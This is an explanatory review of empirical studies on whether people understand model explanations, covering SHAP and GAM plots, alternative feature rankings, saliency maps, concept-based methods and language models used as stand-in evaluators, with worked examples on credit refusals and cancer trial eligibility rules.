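The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

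The survey also asked what the axes of each plot represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value.

| Description of the score axis | Plot for one prediction | Plot for one feature | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

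These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, so they don't show how many SHAP users could define a SHAP value. The question is also hard, since a person can pick out the longest bar without being able to say what its length measures. But the wrong answers matter, because many of the people who gave them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, with more confidence and less mental effort. Shapley values may not be the cause, since the SHAP group saw a different model, built from boosted decision trees, and differently designed plots.

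People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They also tended to have less confidence in the explanations and the model. The correlations with confidence, −0.17 and −0.27, account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong.

### Four rankings instead of one

The usual global ranking, by mean absolute SHAP value, can hide a feature that strongly affects predictions for a few people. In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana, Lundberg and colleagues studied whether seeing other rankings would help.

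They first interviewed ten developers who had used tools of this kind, nine of them with experience of SHAP. All ten used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew that it could miss rare but influential features. Seven of them then took part in the main study. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking and more detailed SHAP plots, followed by a second notebook that added three more rankings:

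- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values.
- The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which reduces the effect of extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring the sign.

On the census data, investment losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Investment gains ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value (0.43) but were among the top three for 34%.

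Five of the seven developers looked for features whose position differed between rankings and used them as starting points for investigation. One developer, working with medical data, used the top-three ranking to choose a feature to examine and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that was probably an error in the records.

The extra rankings also made participants less certain that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the earlier study had found so much overconfidence, but they did not measure whether participants also became more accurate. Everyone saw the simple notebook first, so some of the new doubts could have come from spending longer with the data. Several participants said they might not have time to compare four rankings at work.

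### Heat maps and the reason for a prediction

An explanation of an image classifier is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, that highlights the most important pixels. In their TCAV paper, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether people can tell from such maps which concept a network relies on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The share of wrong captions differed between networks, so some learned to use the caption and others the picture. The researchers then removed the captions from the test photographs to identify the networks that relied on them, because those networks became much less accurate.

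Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV's scores reflected which concept the networks used, but the workers never saw these scores. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better.

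In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a more general test of whether an explanation teaches people how a classifier works. They asked people to predict the classifier's answers for new images. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three tasks and, after screening, analysed responses from about 240 people per task.

1. In the husky and wolf task, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
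2. In the leaf task, it distinguished two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by leaf shape.
3. In the fox task, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were ones that it had got wrong.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map might reveal the answer. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier.

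The utility score is the accuracy of people who saw a type of map divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, combined over the three sessions. One type comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight broad regions. In the last session of the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 84.1% of the time and those without maps were right 62.9% of the time, a ratio of 1.34. An asterisk marks results that were significantly better than no map.

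| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heat maps helped people notice the biased background and, to a lesser extent, learn the differences between leaves, but they didn't help at all with the foxes. The study did not include SHAP. The most similar method in the table is integrated gradients, which also has local accuracy, but people might read SHAP maps differently.

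Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since the control maps lowered accuracy only slightly in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third.

Colin and colleagues scored each method with a deletion test, an automated test that researchers use to compare attribution methods. It removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the class score falls. The methods that did well on this test were not the ones that helped people most, and on the husky and leaf tasks some of the best performers were among the least useful. Lundberg and Lee's digit test works in a similar way, so SHAP's success there is weak evidence that SHAP maps help people.

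Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour made the difference. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, so the foxes could have been harder for some other reason.

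### Showing people concepts instead

Concept-level explanations are meant to show what a model responds to in an image, which heat maps leave out. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, their method for extracting concepts from image crops, on people in three scenarios and concluded that it was useful. CRAFT shows people where each concept appears, as a heat map would, but it also shows example images of the concept. The study is therefore a fair test of CRAFT as a whole, but any advantage could come from the extra examples instead of the concepts themselves.

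The evidence is mixed. Colin and colleagues describe another study in which people tried to identify what had biased a classifier, using artificial images for which the researchers knew the right answer. They did no better with concept-based or counterfactual explanations than with no explanation.

Many studies of concepts measure whether people recognise them. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five candidate concepts from the same class, choosing up to three or none. They also described each concept they recognised in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar these descriptions were. High scores on these measures would show that people see the same thing in a concept, but not that the network uses it. In Yeh and colleagues' test with 15 shapes, people agreed strongly about concepts that were irrelevant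 to the network.

*FaCT* (2025) combines the two kinds of explanation. Participants saw the ten images that activated a concept most, either alone or with a map of the pixels responsible for that activation. No participant saw both versions of the same concept, so nobody could carry an answer over from one to the other. The 38 people who completed the survey each answered 46 of its 460 questions, so each question received about four answers on average.

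*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) directly compares explanations based on features with explanations based on groups of features. The thesis is about models that predict whether students will pass an online course. Participants compared four explanations for the same student on five criteria. One explanation listed the importance of all 180 combinations of a behaviour and a week. Another combined the behaviours into concepts such as "proactivity" and listed the importance of each concept. These importances were built into the models rather than calculated with SHAP.

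The comparison resembles the choice a teacher would face, but it measures what people think of an explanation, not whether they can use it correctly. Each explanation also came from a different model, and the thesis acknowledges that their presentation could have influenced the ratings. People may dislike a list of 180 numbers even if every number is accurate and useful.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby and colleagues (2025) varied model accuracy and type of explanation separately. Their models were concept bottlenecks, in which every prediction passes through named concepts. They assigned members of the public to eight groups, four using an accurate model and four using an inaccurate one. For each model, one group had no explanation, one saw the concepts, one could also correct the concepts, and one had saliency maps in addition.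 Including an inaccurate model is important because when a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will look helpful.

Even fully correct explanations have limits. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. The explanations looked like feature attributions, and the researchers made them 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge because the data meant nothing to them.

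Less correct explanations reduced the number of participants who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Average accuracy can hide this pattern. If half of a group predicts perfectly and the other half guesses between two options, the average is 75%, although nobody performs at that level.

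### Language models in place of people

Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task costs about $50. That is cheap for a study with human participants, but comparing thousands of combinations of methods, models and datasets this way would be expensive. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the human participants with language models.

Their test has the same logic as Colin and colleagues'. A language model receives a description of the task and a list of concepts with their importance for each class. In some versions, it also receives example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without any explanation of those texts. More accurate predictions indicate a better explanation.

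The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The researchers extracted concepts from the last layer before the output, measured their importance as gradient times input, and usually described each concept by the five words that activated it most. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, for about $7.

Accuracy on one dataset isn't comparable with accuracy on another, so Poché and colleagues ranked methods by how many others they beat. One method beats another if it has the higher accuracy in more of the combinations. For comparison, the table also includes results for giving no explanation and for treating the network's raw activations as if they were concepts. ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions that vary independently of each other, and SVD (singular value decomposition) is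 closely related to PCA.

| Source of the concepts | GPT-4o-mini, all settings | GPT-4o-mini, smaller set | Gemini 1.5 Flash, smaller set | Gemini 1.5 Pro, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ICA | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Raw activations | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

NMF ranked first with all three language models, which is consistent with its good all-round results on images. But it requires non-negative activations, so the researchers could use it only with classifiers they had retrained for this purpose. They recommend sparse autoencoders or ICA for other classifiers.

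Other results are less encouraging for concept extraction. On the smaller set, describing individual raw activations by their top words helped two of the three language models more than any other method except NMF. On the full set, PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation.

The experiment showed a drawback of using language models. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini could already recognise a surgeon's biography, and the researchers suspect that it classified the biographies without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". People also bring outside knowledge to a task, but probably not the same knowledge. Colin and colleagues controlled for outside knowledge by choosing images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so knowing the right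 answer did not help predict the classifier's output.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order as the language models did. Agreement among the three models isn't proof, since they may share the same tendencies. Poché and colleagues also say that the models did not really understand the classifiers they were predicting. And the test can't measure whether people trust plots they have misread, as Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists.

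*ConSim* compares concept-based methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether concepts help more than SHAP values. It is presented as the first work to test concept-based explanations by having someone predict the model's outputs, although the tests of CRAFT on people came earlier. It may be most useful for narrowing a long list of methods to two or three worth testing on people.

### What developers use explanations for

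The ten developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used explanations to find errors, improve models, persuade colleagues to trust a model and learn about the subject itself. They mentioned more than 40 strategies, including looking for outliers in plots and asking a specialist about anything that seemed odd. The researchers note that these purposes match those in an earlier study of industry practice, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020).

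These findings don't establish how common such uses are across companies. Okeson and colleagues recruited partly by writing to people who had contributed to explanation software or blogged about it, who are probably more skilled and enthusiastic than most users. Their interviews do show that SHAP results often reach people who never see the software. A developer who uses a bar chart to persuade a colleague shows them the ranking of features but may not mention the doubts about it.

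Kaur and colleagues saw a similar risk in their survey. Some participants said they would convince a customer to accept the model by pointing to the plots or asking the customer to trust their judgement.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit is legally entitled to know the lender's specific reasons. An obvious way to produce these with SHAP is to list the features with the most negative values. For the applicant with a score of 0.68, the refusal letter would list debt first and years in the job second.

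However, the main reason can depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Suppose a bank lends at 0.70 or above and uses this model, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

$$f = 0.5 + 0.004 \times \text{income} - 0.01 \times \text{debt}.$$

An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 0.64. The average customer has an income of 50 and a debt of 4, and the average approved customer has an income of 80 and a debt of 8.

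| Compared with | Average score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 0.66 | +0.04 | −0.06 | Debt |
| Approved customers | 0.74 | −0.08 | −0.02 | Income |

Both rows are correct. The comparison with approved customers seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but a bank that uses its whole customer table as background data will send the other reason. She can't tell from either reason what to do. Under this model, she could reach 0.70 by paying off 6 of her 10 in debt or by earning 15 more. The bank can calculate both figures from the model without SHAP.

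Lists of reasons that each look acceptable can also reveal unequal treatment when someone compares them across applicants. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race. Both get the loan, but the explanations show that the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

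Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias, and argue that a fairness check has to cover a model's reasons as well as its decisions. The example is a good argument for comparing explanations between groups, but similar explanations don't prove that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard say that explanations calculated after training can never certify fairness. One reason is that a dishonest developer can hide discrimination from such methods.

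### Near-zero values in a study of cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues list clinical trials, intensive care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry among the areas where researchers have used methods like SHAP to answer "what if" questions. In their main example, a study of cancer trials, researchers wanted to know whether dropping an eligibility rule would change a trial's hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rate of patients who get a treatment with that of patients who don't. The researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect.

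A small example with two rules shows why Bilodeau and colleagues object to this reading.

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Adding rule A first lowers the ratio by 0.05, and adding it second raises the ratio by 0.05:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.70) = 0.$$

A researcher who read this as "no effect" would expect the ratio to stay at 0.75 if a trial with both rules dropped rule A. Instead, it would fall to 0.70, so the treatment would look more effective.

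The numbers in this example had to cancel exactly to give a value of zero. A rule that has no effect in any combination also gets a value of zero, and in a real trial that may often be the right explanation for a near-zero value. Recalculating the hazard ratio without the rule can distinguish the two cases, which the Shapley value alone can't do. This check takes almost no extra computation because the Shapley calculation already requires hazard ratios for many combinations of rules.

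### Concept-level explanations outside research

In the studies described so far, the clearest practical example of a concept-level explanation comes from a network that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV helped a doctor see why the network overestimated the severity of mild cases. This was a demonstration by the researchers who invented TCAV, not a report of routine clinical use.

Furby and colleagues found no earlier studies that had evaluated concept bottleneck models on real-world tasks. They add that nobody had shown whether people and models do better together when people can correct the concepts. The closest evidence they describe is an experiment in which people used concept explanations to remove unhelpful concepts from a model. This worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than retraining the model.

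There is currently little published evidence of how concept-level explanations affect doctors' decisions. Companies and hospitals may be using these explanations without publishing anything about it.
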